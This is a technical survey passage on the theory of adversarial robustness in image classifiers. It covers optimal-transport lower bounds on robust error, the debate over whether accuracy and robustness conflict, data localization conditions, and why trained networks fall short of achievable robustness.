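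Suppose four equally likely images lie on a line, with cats at 0 and 1 and dogs at 1.5 and 4, and the attacker's budget is 0.3. Only the cat at 1 and the dog at 1.5 are within 0.6 of each other, which is twice the budget. The attacker can move both to 1.25, so every classifier fails on at least one of them, and robust error is at least 1/4. A classifier that answers "cat" below 1.1 and "dog" above it reaches this limit, because the attacker can push the cat at 1 across the boundary but can't move the dog at 1.5 below 1.2. If the boundary is at 1.25 instead, clean accuracy is still perfect, but the attacker can push both images across and robust error rises to 1/2.

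### Pairing off two classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this reasoning into an exact formula for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, moving a cat onto a dog costs 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest average cost of moving all the cats onto the dogs, then

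lowest adversarial risk = (1 − C)/2

In the four-image example, the optimal plan pairs the cat at 1 with the dog at 1.5, at a cost of 0, and the cat at 0 with the dog at 4, at a cost of 1. C is therefore 1/2, and the lowest risk is 1/4, as before.

If conflicting pairs have no image in common, the classifier must make at least one error on each pair, which proves one half of the result. For a finite set of images, the other half follows from a theorem of König and Egerváry. Under this theorem, the largest number of such pairs equals the smallest number of images whose removal ends all conflicts. A classifier can accept errors on those images and assign the right label to everything within ε of each remaining one.

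Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, gave an equivalent form that uses expansions. If P and Q are the distributions of the two classes, then

C = sup over regions U of [ P(U) − Q(U_2ε) ]

where U_2ε is the 2ε-expansion of U. High robustness is possible if some region contains most of one class and its expansion contains little of the other. In the theorems about concentration, an expanding error region does harm by reaching any input at all. Here, an expansion matters only if it reaches the other class. Two classes can therefore each be highly concentrated and still allow a perfectly robust classifier, as Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres do at small budgets. Dohmatob also showed that the transport cost gives a lower bound on risk for attacks that no norm describes, such as erasing pixels.

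### Three or more classes

With more classes, three or more images may conflict at once. Dai and colleagues handle this with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. Let p_v be the share of the data that image v represents, and let q_v be the probability that a classifier, which may be randomised, labels it correctly under the worst attack. Whenever images from different classes have balls with a point in common, their values of q can add up to at most 1, because the label probabilities at that point add up to 1. Each such group is a hyperedge, and the images and hyperedges together form the conflict hypergraph. The highest possible robust accuracy is

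max Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every image and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over every hyperedge

A classifier can achieve any values of q that meet these conditions. At each point in pixel space, it gives each label a probability equal to the largest q among that class's images within ε of that point. The images with these largest values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The classifier can assign any remaining probability to any label.

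The program also shows when randomness helps, as it did with the five classes in a ring. Suppose images of a cat, a dog and a frog are equally likely and lie 1.9ε apart in ℓ2 distance. Each pair of balls overlaps, but no point lies in all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the images, but tossing a coin in each overlap raises robust accuracy from 1/3 to 1/2. If the images are only 1.7ε apart, the three balls share a point, so the three values of q can add up to at most 1 and randomness no longer helps. Randomness doesn't help with two classes either, because cats and dogs would have to alternate around a ring, which is impossible with an odd number of images.

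In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) derived the same kind of limit using optimal transport between as many distributions as there are classes. In practice, the number of hyperedges makes such limits hard to compute. For the CIFAR-10 training images at an ℓ2 budget of 4, Dai and colleagues needed about three minutes to compute a bound from pairs alone and nearly three hours with triples. The calculation with groups of four didn't finish within a day.

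Leaving out larger groups removes conditions from the program, so it can only raise the computed limit on robustness. The effect seems small. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, and none of them changed the bound. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, also concluded that they could safely leave out the larger groups, and tested their algorithms on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

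*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the limit for cross-entropy and several other losses, and obtains tighter bounds for networks trained on cross-entropy. Most networks are trained on this loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. In the four-image example, a classifier that gives the dog at 1.5 full probability has an infinite cross-entropy on the cat at 1. The lowest possible average loss is 0.35, which a classifier reaches by giving each label a probability of 1/2 where the balls overlap. If no images conflict, a classifier can be certain and right everywhere, so the lowest cross-entropy is zero too.

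### Few conflicts in image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied their formula to two classes at a time, with 2,000 training images from each. They computed the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs within twice the budget as conflicting, and used a standard matching algorithm to find C. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where every pair conflicts.

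For ℓ2 perturbations, conflicts appeared at smaller budgets on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart. Even so, adversarial training stopped converging at smaller budgets on CIFAR-10 (above 1.5) than on MNIST (above 3.8).

Dai and colleagues found the same contrast with all ten classes. On the CIFAR-10 training set, the lowest possible error was zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, but the best certified classifiers at the time had error rates of 60% and 80%. Part of that gap may come from the verifiers, which fail to certify some safe images, but attacks on trained networks also left a large gap. With only planes, birds and ships, and 1,000 training images of each, an adversarially trained network couldn't get its error on those training images much below 60%, when random guessing would give 67%. The lowest possible error at that budget was close to zero.

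Conflicts are so rare because images of different classes lie far apart. The average ℓ2 distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. A typical image therefore has no conflicts until the budget exceeds 4, eight times the usual 0.5. At a budget of 4, birds and deer were the hardest pair of classes to separate.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

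If the classes are far apart, a classifier should be able to be both accurate and robust, but adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss might be unavoidable, and proved that it is for an artificial dataset.

Each input in this dataset has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label. If η is 3/√d and there are 10,000 weak features, η is only 0.03, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

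An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which gives the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class. A classifier that relies on their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on the data distribution they studied, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, and at most 76% for one with 96%.

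In 5% of −1 inputs, the strong feature is misleadingly +1. After the attack, a +1 input with an ordinary strong feature looks exactly like one of these. A classifier that is 99% accurate on each class must answer "−1" for at least 80% of the misleading inputs, because errors on 20% of them amount to 1% of all −1 inputs, the most it can get wrong. It therefore answers "−1", wrongly, for at least 80% of the attacked +1 inputs that have an ordinary strong feature. These make up 95% of +1 inputs, so it is right on at most 20% of that 95%, which is 19% of all +1 inputs.

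Bhagoji and colleagues traced this kind of trade-off to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the data. They considered two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An ℓ2 attacker can only bring the means closer along the line between them, so the same classifier is best at every budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can shrink every coordinate of μ by ε, which erases those smaller than ε. The most robust classifier has to ignore the erased coordinates, even though they would help it classify clean inputs.

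Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains a selection of ImageNet classes. Images conflict only if this distance is at most twice the budget.

| Dataset | Twice the budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image |
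|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness levels in some pixel value, so no conflict appears until the perturbation budget reaches 27/255. MNIST has no conflicts even at its more common budget of 0.3. The margin is much smaller on SVHN, and the SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with different labels and a very noisy picture. Yang and colleagues also found three duplicate pairs and two very noisy pictures in Restricted ImageNet.

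Yang and colleagues proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy at budget r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. After a perturbation of size r, an image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so its label doesn't change (apart from possible ties at exactly r). They concluded that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from training methods and isn't intrinsic to images.

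Constructing the classifier in this proof requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, not just the images in a dataset. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that the classifier's existence doesn't mean a training method could find it from examples.

Results from trained networks support part of Yang and colleagues' conclusion. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images, while adversarial training gave 83.5% on clean images and 43.5% under a PGD attack at about 8/255. The most robust network on RobustBench now reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together, so the loss of clean accuracy seen in 2020 was much larger than any necessary trade-off, though a smaller one could still exist.

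*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows how small the trade-off can become for two classes with smoothly varying densities. The distance between the boundaries of the most robust and the most accurate classifiers is at most proportional to the budget ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, not only linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let the budget shrink, whereas the trade-off in the artificial dataset appears when the budget is twice the size of the weak signals. The constants in the newer theorem depend on the data and grow with dimension, so it doesn't show that 8/255 is a small budget for photographs.

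### From a sample to the whole population

All these measurements concern images in a dataset, but intrinsic robustness concerns the whole distribution. A finite sample contains only some of the possible images, so it misses conflicts. On average, the lowest robust error on a sample can't exceed the lowest on the population, because the best classifier for the population has the same average error on samples as on the population, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample. Bounds of this kind therefore tend to overstate how much robustness is possible.

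The bias appears in figures that Dai and colleagues calculated for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. At every ℓ2 budget, the lowest possible error is higher for the full training set than for the smaller sample, which has about a sixth as many images.

| ℓ2 budget | 1,000 images per class | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% |
| 3.0 | 8.77% | 10.98% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% |

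Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements don't establish perfect robustness for the underlying distribution. They argued that images close to an image of another class must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. But the absence of close pairs shows only that two images drawn at random from different classes are very unlikely to be close. Many images could still be close to an image of another class that the sample doesn't include.

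The artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, which was built to have a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, is a good test of the argument. With 3,071 weak features, each input has 3,072 values, like a CIFAR-10 picture. The budget of 2η is then 0.11, so two inputs with different labels conflict if they differ by at most 0.22 in every feature. In a sample of 50,000, any two inputs with different labels almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, because there are so many features. The sample therefore contains no conflicts, and the calculated limit on robust accuracy is 100%. The true limit is 95%, and any classifier with near-perfect clean accuracy has almost no robustness, so the separation test would miss the trade-off.

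For CIFAR-10, the limit depends heavily on what one assumes about the space between known images. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the training images have no conflicts, which gives a limit of 100%, while Zhang and Sun's blurring gave 67.49%. The first figure is probably too high and the second probably too low.

More careful statistics can't remove this uncertainty. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, the lowest risk calculated from a large sample follows a bell curve around its own average. That average is biased, so a narrow margin of error around it could still exclude the true value. They also proved a version of this result centred on the population value, but only for a smoothed form of the risk.

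Collecting more images would help very slowly. Morris and colleagues extended their theorem to finite samples, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with dimension. They roughly estimate that it takes at least (1/ε)^d examples in d dimensions to put one in every ball of radius ε. For ε = 0.1, that is already 10 billion examples in ten dimensions.

Because of this bias, finding many conflicts in a sample is stronger evidence than finding none. When a sample has many, as the MNIST digits do at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the population almost certainly has at least as many, which limits the robustness of any classifier. The CIFAR-10 images have none at the usual budgets, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for them, but the limit for new images remains unknown. Guaranteeing that a robust classifier also exists for new images requires an assumption about where they lie, for example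 that most of each class is confined to a very small part of pixel space.

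## When data confined to small regions allows a robust classifier

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) worked out how tightly the data must be confined for a robust classifier to exist, and what further condition guarantees one. They study classes whose probability lies mostly in a region of very small volume, a property they call "concentration". Later authors call it localization to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Their theorems require no minimum error rate and allow for ambiguous pictures because they use the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example.

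### What a robust classifier requires

Let q be the distribution of one class in a space with n dimensions. The class is (C, ε, δ)-localized if there is a region S such that

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C × exp(−nε)

The region contains all but a fraction δ of the class, and the upper bound on its volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. Pal and colleagues scale distances so that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The same ε is then both the rate at which the bound shrinks and the attacker's ℓ2 budget.

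Their first theorem shows that if a classifier's adversarial risk at budget ε is at most δ, then at least one class is localized, where C is the volume of the region the classifier labels as that class. If K classes are equally common, all of them are localized, but with Kδ in place of δ. With ten classes and a robust accuracy of 95%, Kδ is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that at least half of each class lies in a small region.

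The proof has four steps:

1. Adversarial risk is an average over classes, so at least one class, say "cat", has a risk of at most δ.
2. Let A be the region that the classifier labels "cat". A picture of a cat is safe only if everything within ε of it is also in A. At least 1 − δ of the cats must therefore lie in a smaller region A′, which is what remains of A after it shrinks by ε on every side.
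3. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, expanding any region by ε raises the nth root of its volume by at least ε times the nth root of the volume of the unit ball. Expanding A′ by ε produces nothing outside A, so Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A′)^(1/n) + ε × Vol(ball)^(1/n).
4. Since A lies inside the ball, its volume is no larger than the ball's. This gives Vol(A′) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ × Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε) × Vol(A).

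The proof also assumes that the data lies at least ε inside the edge of the ball, so that the attacker can't leave it.

For CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 28.2 contains every possible image with a margin of 0.5. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 1.8% of that radius, and 0.982^3,072 is about 10^−24. The safe images of a class can therefore occupy at most about 10^−24 of the volume that the classifier assigns to the class.

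This requirement is much weaker than it sounds, because in 3,072 dimensions, reducing a ball's radius by 1.8% also leaves about 10^−24 of its volume. The constant C can weaken the condition further, because the cube of all possible pictures fills less than 10^−900 of the ball around it. If C is a large fraction of the ball's volume, even a class spread evenly over the whole cube counts as localized, although Shafahi and colleagues proved that most pictures in such a class are vulnerable. Pal and colleagues give a simpler example of robustness with little localization. If 95% of pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has an adversarial risk of 5% at any budget, and its "dog" region is the entire space.

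Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localized, because people recognise them robustly. The inference is reasonable, but we learn little about images from it because so many distributions are localized.

### Why the regions must also be separate

Localization alone can't guarantee robustness. If images of cats and dogs had the same distribution within one tiny region, both classes would be localized, but no classifier could tell them apart, even without an attacker.

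Pal and colleagues therefore define strong localization, which requires a region S_k for each class k with two properties:

- S_k contains at least 1 − δ of class k.
- At most a share τ of class k lies within 2ε of any other class's region.

By their second theorem, some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + τ under these conditions. It assigns the label k to every point that is within ε of S_k and not within ε of another class's region. All other points can have any label.

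Suppose a picture of a cat lies in the cat region and more than 2ε from every other region. After a perturbation of at most ε, it is still within ε of the cat region and more than ε from the others, so the classifier labels it "cat". The attack can succeed only on cat pictures outside the cat region, which make up at most δ of the class, and on those within 2ε of another region, which make up at most τ.

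This proof relies on the gap between the classes, not on their volume. For example, suppose "dark" inputs lie between 0 and 4.7 on a line and "light" ones between 5.3 and 10. The two classes are strongly localized at a budget of 0.3, with δ and τ both zero, even though they fill 94% of the interval from 0 to 10. In many dimensions, a gap leaves little volume for at least one class, which is why robustness and small volume occur together.

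For two equally common classes, the optimal transport formula gives an upper bound on risk that is half as large. The first class's region contains at least 1 − δ of that class, and the region's 2ε-expansion contains at most τ of the other class, so the lowest possible risk is at most (δ + τ)/2.

Pal and colleagues stress that their result gives no general method for building the classifier, so it is consistent with proofs that robust classifiers can be computationally hard to find.

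### Two crossing sheets

Pal and colleagues illustrate strong localization with two classes in a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Class 1 is spread evenly over the inputs whose first coordinate is within e^(−a)/2 of zero, and class 2 over the inputs whose second coordinate is within the same distance of zero. The other coordinates can take any value. In three dimensions, the classes look like two thin sheets that cross at a right angle.

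Only inputs near the crossing are at risk. An input from class 1 lies within 2ε of the other sheet if its second coordinate is within e^(−a)/2 + 2ε of zero. That coordinate is spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the probability is also e^(−a)/2 + 2ε. Every input lies in its own class's sheet, so δ is zero and

adversarial risk ≤ e^(−a)/2 + 2ε

For a = 5 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.0034 + 0.1, or about 10%.

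The classifier's actual risk is half as large, about 5.2%, because it labels the crossing "1" and an attacker can therefore fool it only on class 2. Making the sheets thinner hardly helps. As *a* increases, their volume approaches zero, but the lowest possible risk falls only to 5% because the sheets still cross.

The robustness comes from the right angle between the sheets, which keeps most of each class away from the other. The sheets aren't localized in the exponential sense. With a = 5, each fills 0.34% of the cube in any number of dimensions, and its localization rate under the formal definition is a/n − 1, which is negative when n is greater than a. The first theorem doesn't apply here, because both sheets extend to the edge of the cube.

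At a budget of 0.5, nearly every input in one class can be paired with a conflicting input in the other, so no classifier does much better than guessing. A typical input in this example has 3,072 dimensions and a length of about 32, so the budget is only about 1.6% of that length.

### A small cap on a sphere

A second example shows how a class can escape the theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable. Besides their result for the cube, Shafahi and colleagues proved one for data on a sphere of radius 1, with distances measured along the surface. If a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the sphere, a random input from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

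1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here V is the highest density of the class divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. An evenly spread class has a V of 1, and the formula then gives more than 99.999% in 100 dimensions at a budget of 0.5.

Pal and colleagues place all of class 1 within a distance of 0.1 from some point P, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and spread class 2 evenly over the rest of the sphere. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost all the area within 0.1 of P is near the edge of that region, so the density of class 1 must rise without limit towards P. V is therefore infinite, and the formula gives no information.

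Even if class 1 were spread evenly over the cap, with no infinite peak, V would be about 10^100 in 100 dimensions. The formula would stay negative until the budget exceeded 2.1, about two-thirds of the distance from P to the opposite side of the sphere.

Pal and colleagues' classifier puts its boundary at the rim of the cap. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can push the outermost 20% of class 1 across the boundary but almost none of class 2, so the overall risk is about 10%. At a budget of 0.1, all of class 1 is vulnerable and the risk is 50%.

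A boundary farther out, at 0.6 from P, works much better. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can't push any of class 1 across it. In class 2, only inputs within 1.1 of P are vulnerable, and in 100 dimensions about one in a million are that close. Concentration of measure helps the classifier here because it keeps nearly all of class 2 near the equator, about 1.57 from P.

None of this contradicts Shafahi and colleagues, who had themselves named extremely high densities as a possible way to escape their bounds.

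### Checking the conditions

Applying these theorems to real data requires finding the regions S_k. The volume condition can't be tested directly on a sample, because any finite set of images has zero volume and is therefore perfectly localized.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaced volume with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a given classifier on a given sample. The classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ exactly when one can choose a set of sample pictures from each class such that:

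- together, the sets contain at least 1 − δ of the sample;
- the classifier gives the right label everywhere within ε of each chosen picture.

The earlier four-image example had cats at 0 and 1, dogs at 1.5 and 4, and a budget of 0.3. The classifier with its boundary at 1.1 meets this condition for δ = 1/4, with the cat at 0 and both dogs as the chosen pictures.

The condition is exact because it nearly restates the definition of robust accuracy. The chosen pictures are those on which no attack succeeds. The condition is more useful as a link between the other two. Chu shows that if a sample is strongly localized, some classifier meets the exact condition, and that meeting it implies a form of localization.

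One can test whether any classifier could be robust on the sample by looking for large sets whose ε-expansions don't overlap between classes. Chu notes that this search is NP-hard. With only two classes, however, the matching algorithm that Bhagoji and colleagues used finds the largest such sets efficiently, though only for the sampled images.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) derived conditions for whole distributions in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. They take S_k to be an ellipsoid around the centre of the class. Standard formulas then give the ellipsoid's volume, the share of the class inside it and, if the clouds have the same shape, the share of another class within 2ε of it.

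These conditions can be far stricter than necessary. An example is two round clouds in 3,072 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a budget ε of 0.5. A ball containing 99% of one cloud has a radius of about 57. The theorem guarantees a robust accuracy of 98% if at most 1% of the other cloud lies within 2ε of this ball, which requires the centres to be more than 22 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the clouds reaches the same accuracy when the centres are only 5.1 apart. At that distance, the balls overlap heavily even though the clouds hardly do.

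Emmanouilidis and colleagues tested several mixtures of two to ten classes. In every setting, a certificate calculated separately for each input guaranteed higher robust accuracy than the bound of 1 − δ − τ from strong localization. A distribution can therefore fail a test of strong localization with ellipsoids and still allow a very robust classifier.

### How localized photographs are

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the localization of real image classes at several resolutions. They used three datasets:

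- VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB contains 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

They shrank large originals to each resolution, so the content stayed the same while the number of pixel values changed. For each class, they drew the smallest box that contained all its pictures, with sides along the principal components. They then calculated

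λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n

The sides of a box with this volume have a geometric mean of e^(−λ) when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average λ of the classes and, for comparison, the λ of each whole dataset.

| Dataset | Average class, 32×32 | Average class, 96×96 | Whole dataset, 32×32 | Whole dataset, 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
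| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side length of the box falls from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96. Its volume therefore shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

Classes packed this tightly have such high densities that the bound of Shafahi and colleagues for the cube gives no information unless the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, exceeds about λ/π. For λ = 0.80, that is an MSE of about 0.25, enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square. The attacks in the study typically needed an MSE between 10^−6 and 10^−4, far too small for the bound to be useful.

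The values of λ depend partly on how Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enlarged the sample. A 96×96 picture has 27,648 values, so a box with nonzero volume needs more than that many pictures per class. VegSeed has only 300, so they made 100 altered versions of each original by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to reproduce the true distribution. In many directions, the width of the box may depend more on these alterations than on how real seeds vary.

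The size of the sample also exaggerates the increase in λ. When a sample has barely more pictures than dimensions, it looks flatter in some directions, by chance, than the distribution it came from. For 30,000 independent pictures from a Gaussian distribution, random-matrix theory implies that this inflates λ by about 0.03 at 32×32 and 0.39 at 96×96. The difference of 0.36 is about a sixth of the increase for VegSeed. The actual inflation may be larger, because 100 versions of one photograph carry less information than 100 separate photographs.

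These problems are unlikely to overturn the basic finding, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar and data with this property fills little of the cube. But this similarity also makes λ a poor guide to robustness. Enlarging pictures by duplicating pixels makes λ infinite, even though Shafahi and colleagues proved that it leaves the limit unchanged at the same MSE.

Another weakness is that most of the localization is common to all the classes, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. At 96×96, λ is 2.46 for all of ResynthDB and only slightly higher, 2.70, for its average class. Guaranteeing robustness would require strong localization, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider testing for it generally intractable with real images and did not attempt it.

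### Networks at higher resolutions

They tested whether higher resolution makes trained networks more robust. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400, the three datasets, and four kinds of training or defence: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. They used PGD to search for the smallest perturbation that would fool each network on each picture it had classified correctly, and recorded the MSE that was enough to fool it on 90% of those pictures.

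By this measure, the networks became easier to attack as resolution increased. Between 64×64 and 400×400, the MSE needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB.

The result is different when measured by total ℓ2 distance, which is √(n × MSE), where n is the number of values in the picture. A 400×400 picture has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one, so the total distance rises unless the MSE falls by a factor of more than 39. The table gives both measures for the most robust network at each resolution.

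| Dataset | MSE, 64×64 | MSE, 400×400 | ℓ2 distance, 64×64 | ℓ2 distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10^−4 | 4.3 × 10^−5 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10^−4 | 5.7 × 10^−5 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10^−5 | 3.1 × 10^−6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The most robust networks therefore became harder to fool at a fixed ℓ2 budget. On Food-30, the distance rose for all 16 combinations of design and defence. On ResynthDB, it fell for seven of the 16, all MobileNet or ResNet networks. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, it fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

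Both measures are valid, but MSE is fairer for comparing the same picture at different sizes. A uniform change in brightness has the same MSE at every resolution, while its ℓ2 distance grows in proportion to the picture's width, or by a factor of 6.25 from 64 to 400 pixels. The distances in the table grew by factors of only 1.3 to 2.6, so the networks lost robustness relative to picture size.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this loss comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of images or the design of the networks. They also proved that in high dimensions, attacks that aim for a particular wrong label need little more distortion than attacks that accept any wrong label. The proof assumes that the density of each class stays bounded as resolution grows, an assumption that their own measurements of λ contradict. In practice, aiming for a particular label multiplied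 the required MSE on VegSeed by 3.8 at 64×64 and 2.3 at 400×400.

At a fixed MSE, the limit itself can't fall as resolution increases. Suppose a classifier shrinks each 256×256 picture to 64×64 by averaging blocks of 4×4 pixels, then applies a classifier trained on pictures of that size. Averaging can't increase the MSE of a perturbation, so the combination is at least as robust as the small classifier. The limit at 256×256 is therefore at least as high as the limit at 64×64.

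Fooling the most robust VegSeed network at 64×64 took a perturbation with an MSE of 6.7 × 10^−4, but fooling the best one at 256×256 took only 7.4 × 10^−5. If PGD came close to finding the smallest perturbations, and if the small network works as well on averaged pictures, then shrinking the 256×256 pictures and classifying them with the small network would have made the larger perturbation necessary there too, though discarding the extra detail might have reduced clean accuracy somewhat. Under those conditions, the ninefold drop would be due to how the larger networks learned, since a more robust classifier was available for the same photographs.

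## Why trained networks fall short of what the data allows

On the seed photographs, training seems to have missed a more robust classifier that was available. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known image classifier is vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
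- Finding one takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

A robust classifier exists for the known CIFAR-10 images at the usual perturbation sizes, so trained networks must fall short because of the data, the computation or the training algorithm. The algorithm fails most clearly along directions in pixel space in which natural images never vary.

### Weights that training leaves alone

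An on-manifold perturbation moves an image to another point on the data manifold, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it off the manifold. For the photographs of a toy truck on a turntable, turning the truck slightly is an on-manifold change. Adding faint speckle is an off-manifold change because no truck angle or lamp height produces it.

A linear classifier shows why off-manifold changes can be so effective. Suppose it has one weight for each of 3,072 pixel values, and the sign of its score decides the label. In the training pictures, only 100 of the values vary, and the other 2,972 are always mid-grey, encoded as 0. The data therefore lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, a flat manifold through the origin. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training picture to the weights. Since the grey values are all 0, their weights keep their initial random values.

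With a standard starting point, those weights have a typical size of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. An attacker who shifts every grey value by 8/255 in the harmful direction changes the score by about 1.3, enough to change the predicted class of any picture with a smaller score. Setting the 2,972 weights to zero would defeat this attack without changing the score of any natural picture. But it wouldn't lower the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't do it. The attack becomes less effective as training raises the scores. At a score of 5, where the usual loss is below 0.01, a shift of 1.3 is too small to change the predicted class.

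Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this reasoning to networks with one layer of m hidden units. Let n be the number of pixel values and g the number of directions perpendicular to the data's subspace. If a of the hidden units are active for a picture, the part of the gradient in those g directions has a length of at least

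√(a × g / (2 × m × n))

In CIFAR-10, 98 principal components hold 90% of the variance. For data confined to 98 dimensions, with half the units active, the formula gives a gradient norm of 0.49. If the gradient stayed constant, an ℓ2 perturbation of about 2 would flip the sign of an output of 1.

Since gradients do change, Melamed and colleagues also proved directly that a perturbation exists. Its direction is the same for every picture, apart from the sign, and its length is at most

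8√2 × |output| × (m/b) × √(n/g)

where b is the number of active units that push the output towards the other label. The constants are too large for this bound to say much about CIFAR-10. With 3,072 pixel values and a 98-dimensional subspace, the theorem covers networks of at most eight hidden units. If b is two of the eight, the bound for an output of 1 is 46, when a typical input has a length of about 55. The gradient result has no such restriction on width.

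Real photographs also vary a little in the remaining directions, so training partly corrects those weights. Starting from smaller weights helps further, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. On MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights made a network harder to fool with perpendicular or unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions.

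Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that starting weights are not the main cause, since their influence disappears if training runs to convergence. In their model, the data forms clusters on parallel flat sheets, each with its own offset from the origin. The offset is constant within a cluster, so the network can use its off-manifold weights to add a fixed amount to the score. It therefore learns these weights from the data, and an attacker can exploit them whatever their starting values were.

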